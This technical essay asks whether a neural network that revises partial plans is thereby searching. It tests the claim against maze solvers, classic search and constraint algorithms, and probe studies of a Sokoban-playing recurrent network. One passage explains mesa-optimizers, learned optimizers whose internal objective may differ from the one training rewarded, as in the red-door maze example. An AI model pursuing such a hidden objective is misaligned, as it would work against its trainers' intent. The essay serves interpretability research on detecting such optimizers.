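# Does revising a partial plan show that a neural network is searching?

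## Search, propagation and the proposed test

A person walking through a maze follows one corridor to a dead end, goes back to the last junction and tries another. Water poured in at the entrance instead runs down every corridor at once, fills the dead ends and eventually comes out at the exit. *Maze solvers demystified and some other thoughts* (Adamatzky, 2017) describes how Masakazu Matsumoto filmed a version of this with a Lego maze, two litres of water and half a litre of milk. The water spread through the whole maze, and the milk then traced the shortest path. The milk takes this path because pressure drops between the entrance and the exit but not between the entrance and any dead end, so the water in the dead ends stays still and keeps the milk out.

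Machines can turn back too. An earlier survey, *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (Adamatzky, 2016), describes Theseus, Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse, which touched an obstacle with its copper whiskers, moved away and set out in another direction. Adamatzky puts Theseus among the solvers that are inside the maze and don't know its layout. The fluids belong with the solvers that have the whole maze before them and map it in parallel before tracing a route.

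Artificial neural networks can also solve mazes and harder puzzles. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Given a puzzle, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce an answer. A correct answer could come from either the walker's method or the water's. But researchers can now read unfinished routes out of the activations of some networks. In a few of these networks, a route grows, stops and gives way to a different one, which looks a lot like the walker turning round.

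### The test and its two halves

The proposed test relies on that resemblance. In its strong form, the test is that a network searches if and only if it revises partial plans. This combines two independent claims. The necessity claim is that every network that searches revises its partial plans, so a network that only extends them is passing information along, as the water does. A single network that searches without revising would refute this claim. The sufficiency claim is that every network that revises its partial plans is searching, which a single network that revises without searching would refute.

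The works closest to the proposed test make weaker claims than its "if and only if". Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. When the network drops a tempting but impossible route, they count this as evidence that it evaluates its plans. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes revising an infeasible or inferior plan as one of several features in a checklist for emergent planning. Rubi Hudson's essay *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) breaks search into ten substeps, including eliminating and modifying options, and argues that finding even some of these in a network would be strong evidence of search.

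The idea is still appealing. A process that drops a failing route for another needs a standard for judging failure and an alternative to switch to, which is already most of what people mean by search. But "revise" is a loose word that can also describe a thermostat, which reverses itself whenever the room gets too warm. Hudson uses the thermostat as the standard example of a *control* process, which deals with one option at a time by a set rule, as opposed to a *selection* process, which can produce many options, score them and pick one. Hudson also concedes that a determined reader could describe the thermostat as searching over "up" and "down".

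"Search" is not much better defined. In *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay, NicholasKees and janus observe that most people agree that textbook route-finding and game-playing algorithms are search, but disagree about natural selection and gradient descent, the procedure that trains most networks by many small corrections. Hudson tried to write a definition that covered every case and judged the result too broad to be useful. This report uses a narrower definition, in which *search* means finding a solution by generating alternative candidates, evaluating them and choosing among them. This is close to the definition in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), in which a process generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A later paper from the same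 group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), lists the parts a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of which state follows from which action, a rule for what to explore next and a way of valuing the results. Neither account mentions revising a plan. A process that generated all its candidates at once, scored them and took the best would satisfy both, so the claim that revision is necessary for search doesn't follow from the definition and needs its own argument.

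*Propagation*, the supposed opposite of search, means spreading information between neighbouring elements by a fixed local rule, without picking out candidates and trying them. Two examples are the water and the 1961 Lee algorithm named in Adamatzky's title. The algorithm numbers the squares of a maze outwards from the destination, and each square's unnumbered neighbours get the next number up.

Much of the interest in the distinction comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that fits this description is a *mesa-optimizer*. The definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap, which keeps water in the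 bottle but runs no optimization, is not an optimizer. The concern is that a mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. In the paper's toy example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and may learn to look for red things instead. A dependable sign of internal search would tell researchers which networks might have such an objective. It would not be conclusive, because the definition also requires an explicit objective, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them. The Sokoban network shows how much depends on interpretation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search by generating and comparing several plans, while Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the same trained network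 as proof that mesa-optimizers exist.

### Turning back and working backwards

A *partial plan* is an incomplete sequence of future actions or steps that a network represents before it acts or answers. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Bush and colleagues refer to *potential* future actions, which allows for plans that the network drops and never carries out. *Commitment* is a state in which the activations represent one alternative as the plan and suppress the others. *Retraction* is the withdrawal of an earlier commitment.

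*Backtracking* is retraction that is caused by a detected failure and followed by a return to an alternative left open earlier. This is the ordinary sense in computer science. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) describes a search that extends a partial solution step by step, retracts a decision when the path fails and explores an alternative. In Donald Knuth's textbook version, which *Circuit Transformer* (2024) reproduces in an appendix, when the algorithm has no values left to try at one position, it steps back to the previous position, undoes the changes it made there and tries the next value. Inside a network, the counterpart of Knuth's check on each value would be a *failure signal*, meaning activity that marks a partial plan as blocked or bad and could cause its retraction. A *monotonic update*, by contrast, only adds to a representation, or only removes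 from it, and never undoes an earlier change. For example, a flood is monotonic because wet squares stay wet.

*Backward chaining* means building a path from the goal towards the start. It differs from backtracking, which retracts steps already taken. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a network that starts at the goal node of a tree and climbs one level with each layer, without retracting anything. The network in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) also appears to work backwards from the goal, by merging stretches of path, and this should not be mistaken for backtracking either.

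Some papers use "backtracking" and "propagation" in senses that could confuse readers. In *How language models extrapolate outside the training data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) train language models to write out a map of a grid before giving a route. In the last stage of the map, called "backtracking", the model has already reached the goal and retraces the steps from there to the start. It does this without any failure having prompted it, and it doesn't switch to an alternative. When the map is built from the goal end instead, "backtracking" runs forwards, from start to goal. The paper also uses "propagation" to mean predicting which square each move leads to. By contrast, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues show a chain of moves in the Sokoban network growing backwards from a target, which is backward chaining. The chain then runs into a wall and loses its last stretch, which may be backtracking.

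### How to read a plan and test what it does

Researchers usually read information from a network's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen piece of information. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the Sokoban board, which direction a box would next leave it. The five possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, and the rest of the game shows which is correct. The network keeps 32 numbers, g, for each square in each layer. For each answer, the probe has a list of 32 learned numbers, w. It multiplies g by w entry by entry, adds up the products and picks the answer with the highest total. The probe has only 160 learned numbers, so it has little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. Similar probes trained on the raw board did far worse, so the information must come largely from the network's own computation.

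Applying the probe to every square produces a board full of arrows, which tend to join up into routes. The network is recurrent, meaning that it repeats the same computation on its own earlier results. Each pass is called a *tick*, and this network runs three ticks before every move. Reading the arrows after each tick shows the plan taking shape, including routes that appear and then vanish.

A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. In the Sokoban work, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a probe for the player's own future movements that scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Yet when they changed the activations to make this probe read differently, the player's next move changed to match in only about 7% of cases on average. If a probe finds no retraction, the network may not retract,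 or the probe may be trained to detect the wrong thing. *Searching for Search* points out that a network may hold its candidates in a form that the probe cannot pick up, or may work with threats and bottlenecks instead of whole solutions.

This is why the stronger evidence comes from an *intervention*, an experiment that changes activations or weights to see what they cause. The simplest kind reuses the probe. Bush and colleagues add w for the answer they want to the activations, replacing g with g + w, and watch whether the player follows the new route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues make the smallest change that lifts the probe's reading to a chosen level α. If h stands for the activations and p for the probe's numbers, the new activations are

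h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

and nothing changes where the reading is already high enough. Another method, activation patching, needs no probe. The experimenter runs the network on a second input, copies the activations of one component into the run on the first, and measures how far the scores of the two possible answers shift. Or one can simply set a component to zero.

None of these interventions is precise. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that a high α can make the player act at random while a low one may do nothing, and they suspect that editing a single square leaves the network with contradictory information about all the others. A more important problem for the proposed test is that showing that a plan drives the player's moves doesn't explain why the plan changed. To explain that, the experimenter has to find the suspected failure signal, block it, and see whether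 the bad plan survives.

### Four questions

"It revised its plan" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to take them one at a time.

1. Did the network commit to one alternative?
2. Did it withdraw that commitment?
3. Did a detected failure cause the withdrawal?
4. Did a surviving alternative replace the old one and change the output?

For the walker in the maze, the answer to all four questions is yes. The water is a less simple case, because it flows into a dead end only until the dead end is full. Someone who saw only arrows for the direction of flow would see an arrow point down the wrong corridor and then disappear, and might conclude that the water had revised its plan. The first question rules this out, because the water was running down the other corridors all along and had never committed to the wrong one.

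Slime mould is a better test of the second. In one of the experiments that Adamatzky surveys, the mould starts out spread through the whole maze, with food at the entrance and the exit. The tubes that lead nowhere get too little flow, so they shrink and collapse, leaving a thick tube along the shortest route or one nearly as short. The mould does lose these tubes because they lead nowhere, but it filled every corridor from the start, including the one where the last tube remains, so it is removing options from a full set rather than retracting a choice.

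Films of arrows cannot answer the third question, because they look the same whether the network drops a route because it fails or revises a first guess because better information has arrived from the far side of the board. The second can happen through the same local rule that produced the guess. Bush and colleagues are careful to call their examples of abandoned routes "suggestive" of evaluation. The fourth question covers the other half of backtracking, since a network might drop a bad plan without replacing it, or find a better one too late to affect the answer.

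Answering yes to all four questions would establish that a network backtracks. Whether it also searches is a separate judgement, which depends on whether it generated, evaluated and chose among candidates. The sufficiency claim says that every network that backtracks also searches. A process that clearly searches but gets a no to the second question would be a counterexample to the necessity claim.

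## How known algorithms fare under the test

The four questions are easier to answer for an algorithm than for a trained network, because anyone can follow an algorithm's steps on paper. A very small maze is enough. It has six places, joined by the corridors S–A, A–B, S–C, C–D and D–G. The start is S, the goal is G, and B is a dead end. Drawn out, the maze is a single line with the start in the middle:

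B – A – S – C – D – G

A reader can see that the way to G is to the right, but an algorithm that starts at S and learns about each place only when it gets there has to find this out.

### One branch at a time, or all of them

Depth-first search continues from the newest place it has reached and turns back only when there is nowhere new to go. Suppose it tries A before C. It goes from S to A and from A to B, finds nothing beyond B, returns to A and then to S, and finally goes through C and D to G. It makes seven moves, four of them wasted. The answer to all four questions is yes. The search committed to the left-hand branch, withdrew from it because B was a dead end, and switched to C, which it had not yet tried.

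If the same algorithm tries C first, it reaches G in three moves and has no step to withdraw. So we can learn little about the algorithm from a single run without backtracking. Backtracking will appear only if the puzzle contains a wrong turn and the solver takes it.

Breadth-first search moves outwards from S in layers, reaching {A, C}, then {B, D}, then {G}. It records which neighbour it reached each new place from and never changes these records. At the end, it follows them back from G through D and C to S. When it reaches B and finds no exit, it takes the next place in its queue, D. Depth-first search meets the same dead end, but breadth-first search has nothing to undo there because it never committed to the left-hand branch.

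Search in the textbook sense requires keeping alternatives open, but it does not require retracting a choice. *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes the essence of search as pursuing one option while keeping the rest in reserve in case it fails. That description seems to support the necessity claim, but the first strategy the chapter lists is breadth-first search, which explores the reserved options whether or not the first one fails.

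A defender could fairly keep the necessity claim by answering that breadth-first search is propagation rather than search, whatever textbooks call it. When breadth-first search runs from G instead of S, it gives D the number 1, C 2, S 3, A 4 and B 5. The Lee algorithm, a standard case of propagation, assigns exactly the same numbers. The two differ in their bookkeeping, because the textbook version of breadth-first search takes one place at a time from a queue and tests whether it is the goal, while the Lee algorithm fills a whole layer at once by a local rule.

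A\* (pronounced "A-star") is harder to dismiss in this way. It gives every open place a score

f = g + h

where g is the cost of getting there from the start and h is an estimate of the cost still to come, and it always continues from the place with the lowest score. Suppose the estimates happen to be exact. From S, the algorithm scores A at 1 + 4 = 5 and C at 1 + 2 = 3, so it continues from C, then D, then G, and never looks at A again. It has generated two alternatives, evaluated both and chosen one, which is what the working definition of search asks for, and it has withdrawn nothing. This would be true of any maze with a single shortest route.

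Exact estimates are rare, but rough ones can be good enough. In the chapter's running example, a driver in Romania wants to get from Arad to Bucharest. Greedy best-first search ignores g and uses only h, which here is the straight-line distance to Bucharest. It finds a route without expanding any city off that route, although the route is 32 kilometres longer than the shortest one. The necessity claim is therefore false of algorithms in general, though it might still be true of those that networks tend to learn.

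On the same map, A\* with straight-line estimates does switch routes. After Sibiu it expands Rimnicu Vilcea, which scores 413. The next city on that road, Pitesti, scores 417, so the algorithm expands Fagaras instead, which scores 415. Fagaras leads to Bucharest with a score of 450, so the algorithm returns to Pitesti, still at 417, and reaches Bucharest with a score of 418. An observer who saw only the road being extended would see A\* drop a plan and later pick it up again. But A\* dropped it because another road had a slightly lower score, not because it met a dead end, and the dropped road was the best one.

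Bidirectional search runs one search forwards from the start and another backwards from the goal until they meet. In the small maze, the forward half reaches A and C, the backward half reaches D, and one more backward step reaches C, where the two join. This saves a lot of work in larger problems. With ten choices at each step and a solution six steps away, two breadth-first searches generate 2,220 nodes in the worst case, while a single search generates 1,111,110. The backward half is backward chaining and retracts nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues describe plans in the Sokoban network growing from both ends in much this way, and one of the transformers merges paths in a similar way, so two stretches of route that join up are not evidence of backtracking.

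Dead-end filling solves the maze without following any route. It deletes every place, other than the start and the goal, that has only one neighbour left. It deletes B, whose only neighbour is A. That leaves A with only S, so it deletes A too, and S–C–D–G remains. Like the slime mould, the method removes options from a full set. It never commits to A, so the answer to the first question is no. The method may not settle on one route if the maze contains a loop. If a second corridor joined S directly to G, it would still delete B and A, but it would leave both routes to G and could not choose between them.

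### A local rule that reroutes a plan

Suppose that there is such a corridor, with a cost of 10, while every other corridor costs 1. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the cheapest route from every place to G. Each place v keeps an estimate d(v) of its distance to G. G itself has 0 and the others start at infinity. In every round, all the places update at once, using their neighbours' values from the round before:

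d(v) ← min( d(v), min over neighbours u of [ cost(v, u) + d(u) ] )

The next step from v is to the neighbour that supplied v's current value. This counts as propagation under the definition used so far, because every place applies the same fixed rule to its neighbours' values in every round.

| Round | d(D) | d(C) | d(S) | d(A) | d(B) | Next step from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | none |
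| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 10 | ∞ | ∞ | G |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | ∞ | G |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 12 | C |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 | C |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | C |

In round 1, G is the only neighbour of S with a finite value, so the plan at S uses the high-weight corridor to G. Meanwhile, information about a lower-weight route passes from G to D and then from D to C. It reaches S in round 3, and the next step at S changes from G to C. The plan at S has changed completely, although the only computation there was a comparison of a few numbers.

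The answer to the first two questions is yes. In rounds 1 and 2, S holds only one next step because taking the minimum has discarded the others, and in round 3 S replaces that step. The answer to the third is no, because the direct corridor never failed and would have led to G at a cost of 10. This is retraction without backtracking, but the proposed test requires only revision, so a propagation rule passes it.

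Someone could save the sufficiency claim by tightening it, so that only retractions caused by failure count. A small change to the rule makes trouble for this version as well. Take away the expensive corridor and let each place replace its old value every round, even with a higher one:

d(v) ← min over neighbours u of [ cost(v, u) + d(u) ]

The estimates can also start as guesses instead of infinities. In this example, C and D start at their true distances, 2 and 1, and S starts at 1. A and B, on the dead end, start at 0, which is too low. In round 1, the estimated distance from S is 0 + 1 through A and 2 + 1 through C, so S points to A. The estimates at A and B depend only on each other and on S, so they go up by 1 every round. S still points to A in round 2, and the two routes tie at 3 in round 3. In round 4, the estimate through A is 4 and the estimate through C is still 3, so S switches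 to C and stays there.

Over time, the arrow at S appears to behave just like the walker. It points into the dead end, the estimates there get worse because nothing beyond them leads to the goal, and the arrow turns to an alternative that was available from the start. A fixed local rule thus produces behaviour that fits the definition of backtracking very closely, though a strict reader might want a clearer sign of failure than a rising number. The pruning in the Sokoban network, which Taufeeque and colleagues call "a form of backtracking", also works by spreading bad values to neighbouring squares.

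One reply is that Bellman-Ford is a search too. Each minimum compares several possible next steps and keeps the best, so the algorithm generates, evaluates and chooses in many places at once. Uniform-cost search, which is A\* without the estimate h, strengthens this reply. *Solving Problems by Searching* explains it with the example of a driver going from Sibiu to Bucharest. The algorithm first finds a path through Fagaras of length 310, then finds one through Pitesti of length 278 and discards the first. This looks very much like what happened at S, and nobody disputes that uniform-cost search is search.

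Uniform-cost search, however, keeps a list of open places and chooses the one with the smallest distance from the start to expand next. Bellman-Ford updates every place in every round, whether or not the update is needed. This difference may disqualify Bellman-Ford, but the working definition doesn't settle whether "choosing among candidates" means choosing which one to pursue or just keeping the smallest of several numbers.

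Bellman-Ford is a problem for the test whether it counts as propagation or as search. If it is propagation, then revision doesn't guarantee search and the sufficiency claim fails. If it is search, it is consistent with the sufficiency claim but gives another counterexample to the necessity claim. In an ordinary maze, where every corridor is the same length, the first finite value to reach a place always comes by a shortest route, so the next steps never change and Bellman-Ford would be searching without revising.

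The table also shows why it is risky to call a process monotonic without naming the quantity. The distance at S only falls, from infinity to 10 and then to 3, while the next step from S changes from G to C in the same computation. Similarly, in A\*, the set of explored cities only grows, but the route being extended switches back and forth. In such a process, a probe trained on distances to the goal would correctly show steady improvement, and a probe trained on directions would correctly show one plan replaced by another.

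### How constraint solvers divide the work

Engineers who work on constraint satisfaction routinely distinguish propagation from search. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and rules about which values can go together. In Sudoku, for example, each cell is a variable. The encyclopedia entry *Constraint Satisfaction* divides the algorithms into search and consistency inference, and adds that the two interact. The handbook chapter *Constraint Programming* defines inference as passing the information in one constraint to neighbouring constraints, which is how a wave crosses a maze.

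*A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (Davis, Logemann and Loveland, 1962) describes an early program that combines the two, written for an IBM 704 computer. It proves a theorem by showing that the theorem's negation contradicts itself. The negation is written as a list of clauses, each containing several statements, at least one of which must be true. When a clause has only one statement left, that statement must be true. The program then removes every clause that the statement satisfies and deletes the statement's opposite from the others, which can leave more clauses with a single statement. These steps are propagation and involve no guessing.

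When the program runs out of forced statements, it picks a statement p and splits the problem into two smaller ones, one where p is true and one where p is false. It writes one to magnetic tape and works on the other. If a statement and its opposite both appear on the list of things to process, the program has found a contradiction, and it reads the most recent record back from the tape. Davis and colleagues compare the tape to a stack of cafeteria plates, where the last plate on is the first one off.

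All the parts one would like to find in a network are easy to see in this program. The commitment is the value given to p, the failure signal is the clash on the list, and the surviving alternative is the record on the tape. Each failure brings the program closer to a proof, because it has proved the theorem only when every branch has ended in contradiction and the tape is empty.

An earlier version of the program did not guess. If the clauses that contain p are written as (A or p), those that contain its opposite as (B or not-p), and the rest as R, the old rule replaced the whole formula with (A or B) and R, which removes p without trying either value. The new rule checks (A and R), then (B and R), and reports a contradiction only if both contain one. The two rules are equivalent in theory. Davis and colleagues switched to the new one, which backtracks, mainly because the old rule could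 quickly make the formula too long for the little fast memory they had. The old rule also seldom produced new single-statement clauses, while the new one often did.

Much of backtracking's popularity elsewhere comes from its low memory use. *Solving Problems by Searching* estimates that, with ten branches at every step and a solution sixteen steps away, depth-first search needs 156 kilobytes and breadth-first search needs 10 exabytes, assuming 1,000 bytes per node. *Backtracking Search Algorithms* (van Beek, 2006), a survey of the field, similarly compares backtracking, which works on one solution at a time, with dynamic programming, which often needs exponential time and space and does unnecessary work by making all the solutions available.

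This suggests where to expect backtracking in a network. A complete map of distances in a maze of a hundred squares takes only a hundred numbers. A network with some activations for every square has room for them, so it has little reason to try one corridor at a time. When a puzzle's parts interact, there can be too many possibilities to store this way. By the textbook's count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ ways to place eight queens one after another on a chessboard, and no network can give each of them its own activation. To solve hard cases of such puzzles, a network needs either a way to commit to a choice and retract it or some clever summary of the possibilities.

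### How propagation replaces backtracking

Pure backtracking can waste a lot of work by running into the same failure over and over. *Consistency in Networks of Relations* (Mackworth, 1977) discusses this problem, which earlier researchers had named "thrashing". In one of the paper's examples, the last three of five variables can each be the letter a or b, and the fifth must come after the third and before the fourth in the alphabet. This is impossible with only two letters, but a solver that fills the variables in order doesn't detect the contradiction until the fifth. It then revises its most recent choices first, and works back to trying other values for the first two variables, which have nothing to do with the contradiction. As a result, it finds the same contradiction four times.

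The remedy is *arc consistency*. For each pair of variables linked by a rule, the solver deletes any value of the first that has no compatible value left in the second. A deletion can leave values elsewhere without a compatible one, so the solver repeats the check until nothing changes. In the example, the fifth variable cannot be a, because the third would have no earlier letter to take, and it cannot be b, because the fourth would have no later one. These two deletions show that the puzzle has no solution. The method is similar to dead-end filling, which removes B because it has no way onward, then removes A because B has been removed.

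Arc consistency only ever deletes. Mackworth also describes *path consistency*, which deletes pairs of values instead of single ones, and observes that its update has a monotonic effect. He compares the algorithm with Robert Floyd's method for shortest paths. The likeness is easy to see when the two updates are side by side:

- shortest paths: d(i, j) ← min( d(i, j), d(i, k) + d(k, j) )
- path consistency: allowed(i, j) ← allowed(i, j) and ( allowed(i, k) combined with allowed(k, j) )

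The Floyd-Warshall shortest-path algorithm and path consistency both use a third point k to tighten what is recorded between two points i and j. Floyd-Warshall can only lower the recorded distance, and path consistency can only remove permitted pairs of values. Floyd-Warshall can still replace one route with another, as Bellman-Ford does, but arc and path consistency never restore what they have deleted.

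A value that propagation deletes stays deleted until a guess goes wrong. Modern solvers alternate between guessing a value and propagating its consequences, as Mackworth recommended. When such a solver backtracks, van Beek explains, it has to retract both the guess and the constraints that propagation added at that point. Propagation is therefore monotonic only between guesses, and the retractions belong to the search, which fits the proposed test. I suspect that much of the test's appeal comes from this separation of search from propagation, which engineers built in and which training has no particular reason to reproduce.

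How often a solver backtracks depends on how thoroughly it propagates. van Beek illustrates this with six queens on a six-by-six board, none of which may attack another. Suppose that the first two queens stand in row 2 of the first column and row 5 of the second. No solution begins this way. A solver that uses forward checking, which only crosses off squares attacked by queens already on the board, visits four more positions before it gives up, while one that maintains full arc consistency visits none, because propagation soon leaves some column without a free square. Pruning during a search is nearly as old as backtracking. van Beek suggests that Golomb and Baumert's *Backtrack programming* (1965) may have been the first to describe it informally for backtracking in general, under the name "preclusion".

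If propagation could remove every value that belongs to no solution, the solver would never have to backtrack, since any value it picked would be part of a solution. But finding exactly those values is at least as hard as solving the problem. In 1982 Eugene Freuder gave a condition under which a solver can avoid backtracking with less work.

A problem is *k-consistent* if, whenever k − 1 variables have values that break no rule among them, any further variable has a value that fits with them. It is *strongly* k-consistent if the same holds for every number smaller than k. The *width*, w, of an ordering of the variables is the largest number of earlier variables that any one variable shares a rule with. Freuder's condition applies to problems whose rules each link two variables. If such a problem is strongly (w + 1)-consistent, a solver that fills in the variables in that order never needs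 to backtrack.

Each time the solver reaches a new variable, at most w of the earlier ones restrict it. Those already have values that fit together, so by (w + 1)-consistency the new variable has a value that fits with all of them. If the rules link the variables in a tree, each variable has at most one earlier neighbour, so w is 1 and arc consistency, which takes little computation, is enough.

This preparation takes more computation for more tangled problems. Making a problem strongly k-consistent can add a number of new rules exponential in k, and these rules can raise the width, so the solver needs a higher k. According to van Beek, the best algorithm takes time proportional to nᵏdᵏ in the worst case, for n variables with d values each. A solver that meets Freuder's condition does this work before it chooses any values, instead of undoing bad choices later. It is a weaker counterexample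 to the necessity claim than A\* with exact estimates, because after the preparation it can take any remaining value and has nothing left to evaluate.

### Timing the dead ends

In the small maze, we can measure how the time to reach the goal depends on the length of the dead end, without reading a plan. The route from S to G stays at L steps, while the dead end is k places long. In the maze as drawn, L is 3 and k is 2. A depth-first walker that takes the wrong turning first goes k steps in, k steps back and then L steps to the goal, so it makes L + 2k moves. A wave from S reaches G after L rounds, however long the dead end is, because the two branches fill at the same time.

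| Method | Small maze | Route of L steps, dead end of k places |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first, walking back | 7 moves | L + 2k |
| Depth-first, jumping back to the junction | 5 moves and a jump | L + k, and a jump |
| Breadth-first wave from S | 3 rounds | L |
| Bellman-Ford, next step at S | 3 rounds | L |
| Bellman-Ford, every place settled | 5 rounds | L + k |
| Dead-end filling | 2 rounds | k |

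The Bellman-Ford rows are for the maze without the expensive corridor. For a recurrent network, thinking time means the number of ticks before the answer stops changing. If a network backtracks one branch at a time, its thinking time should grow with the length of the dead ends it enters, even when the solution stays the same length. If it spreads a wave, its thinking time should depend only on the length of the solution.

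The measurement can also distinguish two cases that look the same in a recording. In the example with the optimistic guesses, the arrow at S pointed into the dead end and then turned away, just as a walker would. But it turned away in round L + 1, and would have done so however long the dead end was, because the false estimates all rise together. A real walker would take a hundred times as long to turn back from a dead end of two hundred places as from one of two.

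The test can give a false result if the experimenter waits for all the activations to settle instead of just the answer. Bellman-Ford has the right next step at S after three rounds but needs five to finish numbering the dead end, so by that measure a plain wave would look like a backtracker. The result can also be false if the network never enters the dead ends. A depth-first solver that picks its first branch at random takes the wrong one only half the time, so it averages L + k moves if it walks back, and one that has learned to recognise dead ends without entering them might show no growth. The experimenter therefore needs mazes where the network is likely to take the wrong turning, and has to check that it did.

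Dead-end filling is a more awkward confound because it takes one round for each place in the dead end, so its time grows with k even though it never commits to a route. An experimenter can tell it from backtracking by also varying L, the length of the solution. Each extra place in the solution adds a step to the walker's journey but doesn't affect how long dead-end filling takes. Splitting the dead end into many short corridors also helps, because the walker has to visit each one in turn, while dead-end filling clears them all at once, taking one round for each place in the deepest corridor.

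## The Sokoban network: plans that change as it thinks

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. Pushing a box onto a target too early can also make the level unsolvable, if the box then blocks the way to the rest of the board.

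Sokoban is a good game for studying backtracking inside a network because a bad push often can't be reversed. Unlike someone in a maze, who can walk into a dead end and come back out, a Sokoban player often has to do any trying and undoing before making the move.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network for such puzzles called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent unit with a store of numbers, and at each pass it keeps part of the store and overwrites the rest. A ConvLSTM has one such store for every square of the board and updates each from the small patch of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three ConvLSTM layers and runs the stack three times, called ticks, before every move. The top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer at the next tick,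 and the stores carry over from one move to the next. One further connection gives every square a summary of the whole board, but otherwise each tick applies a fixed local rule to neighbouring squares, so the design suits propagation at least as well as search.

The network is *model-free*, which means nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a procedure for looking ahead. It learned from rewards alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, minus 1 for taking a box off, and a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty.

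### Extra time and pacing

Guez and colleagues tested whether the network behaved like a planner, without looking inside it. One of their criteria was that a planner should do better with more time to compute. They forced the network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it ran more ticks on an unchanged board. Its success rate on harder levels rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM, which has no separate store for each square, did not show this improvement.

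This shows that the network's computation is often unfinished when it has to make its first move. It doesn't show what the computation is, because almost any process that works in rounds does better with more rounds. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, for example, gives a better route after three rounds than after one.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps improved its performance by 4.7%, though performance dropped slightly beyond sixteen. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not with none, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no extra time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a shorter account of the same project, add that the extra time made the first three boxes reach their targets later and the last one sooner.

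The network also gains extra time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step carries a penalty. The group recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan that a probe reads at the start of a cycle has an F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at matching moments outside cycles. The score then rises by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles. When the group gave the network six thinking steps first, about three quarters of the early cycles disappeared. When they retrained it with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it stood still in place of many of its circling steps.

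This is good evidence that the network delays its moves until its plan has improved. But a plan can improve by adding steps without removing any, so pacing is compatible with either result of the proposed test.

The number of thinking steps a level needs does not correlate with the number of positions that A\* expands on it, which counts against a search that examines one position at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a probe that reads off the value of each plan, but didn't find one. Mainly for these two reasons, they conclude with low confidence that the network doesn't compare rival plans. They concede that it could be searching with a different heuristic from the one they gave A\*.

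### What the probes read

Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Their probes test whether the network forms plans, and their interventions test whether those plans influence its actions. The case that it evaluates plans depends mostly on examples of plans that change.

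They probed for the direction in which a box will next leave a square and the direction from which the player will next step onto that square. They trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 games played by the network and tested them on 1,000 others. For both directions, the right answer on most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. They therefore used macro F1, which scores each of the five answers (the four directions and "never") separately and takes the average.

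At the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. The same kind of probe trained on the raw contents of the square scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other three. That is a weak baseline, since the contents of one square give very little information about where a box will go. A fairer comparison uses the surrounding 3×3 patch. A probe trained on the patch's raw contents scored 0.40 to 0.42, while one trained on the network's activations over the same patch scored 0.93 to 0.94. Single-square probes for the player's route scored lower than those for boxes, at 0.82 to 0.83 in the middle layer.

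Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained much larger probes, which read a whole layer at once, to predict each of the network's next ten moves. These did only a little better than probes trained on the raw board, so the network seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than a list.

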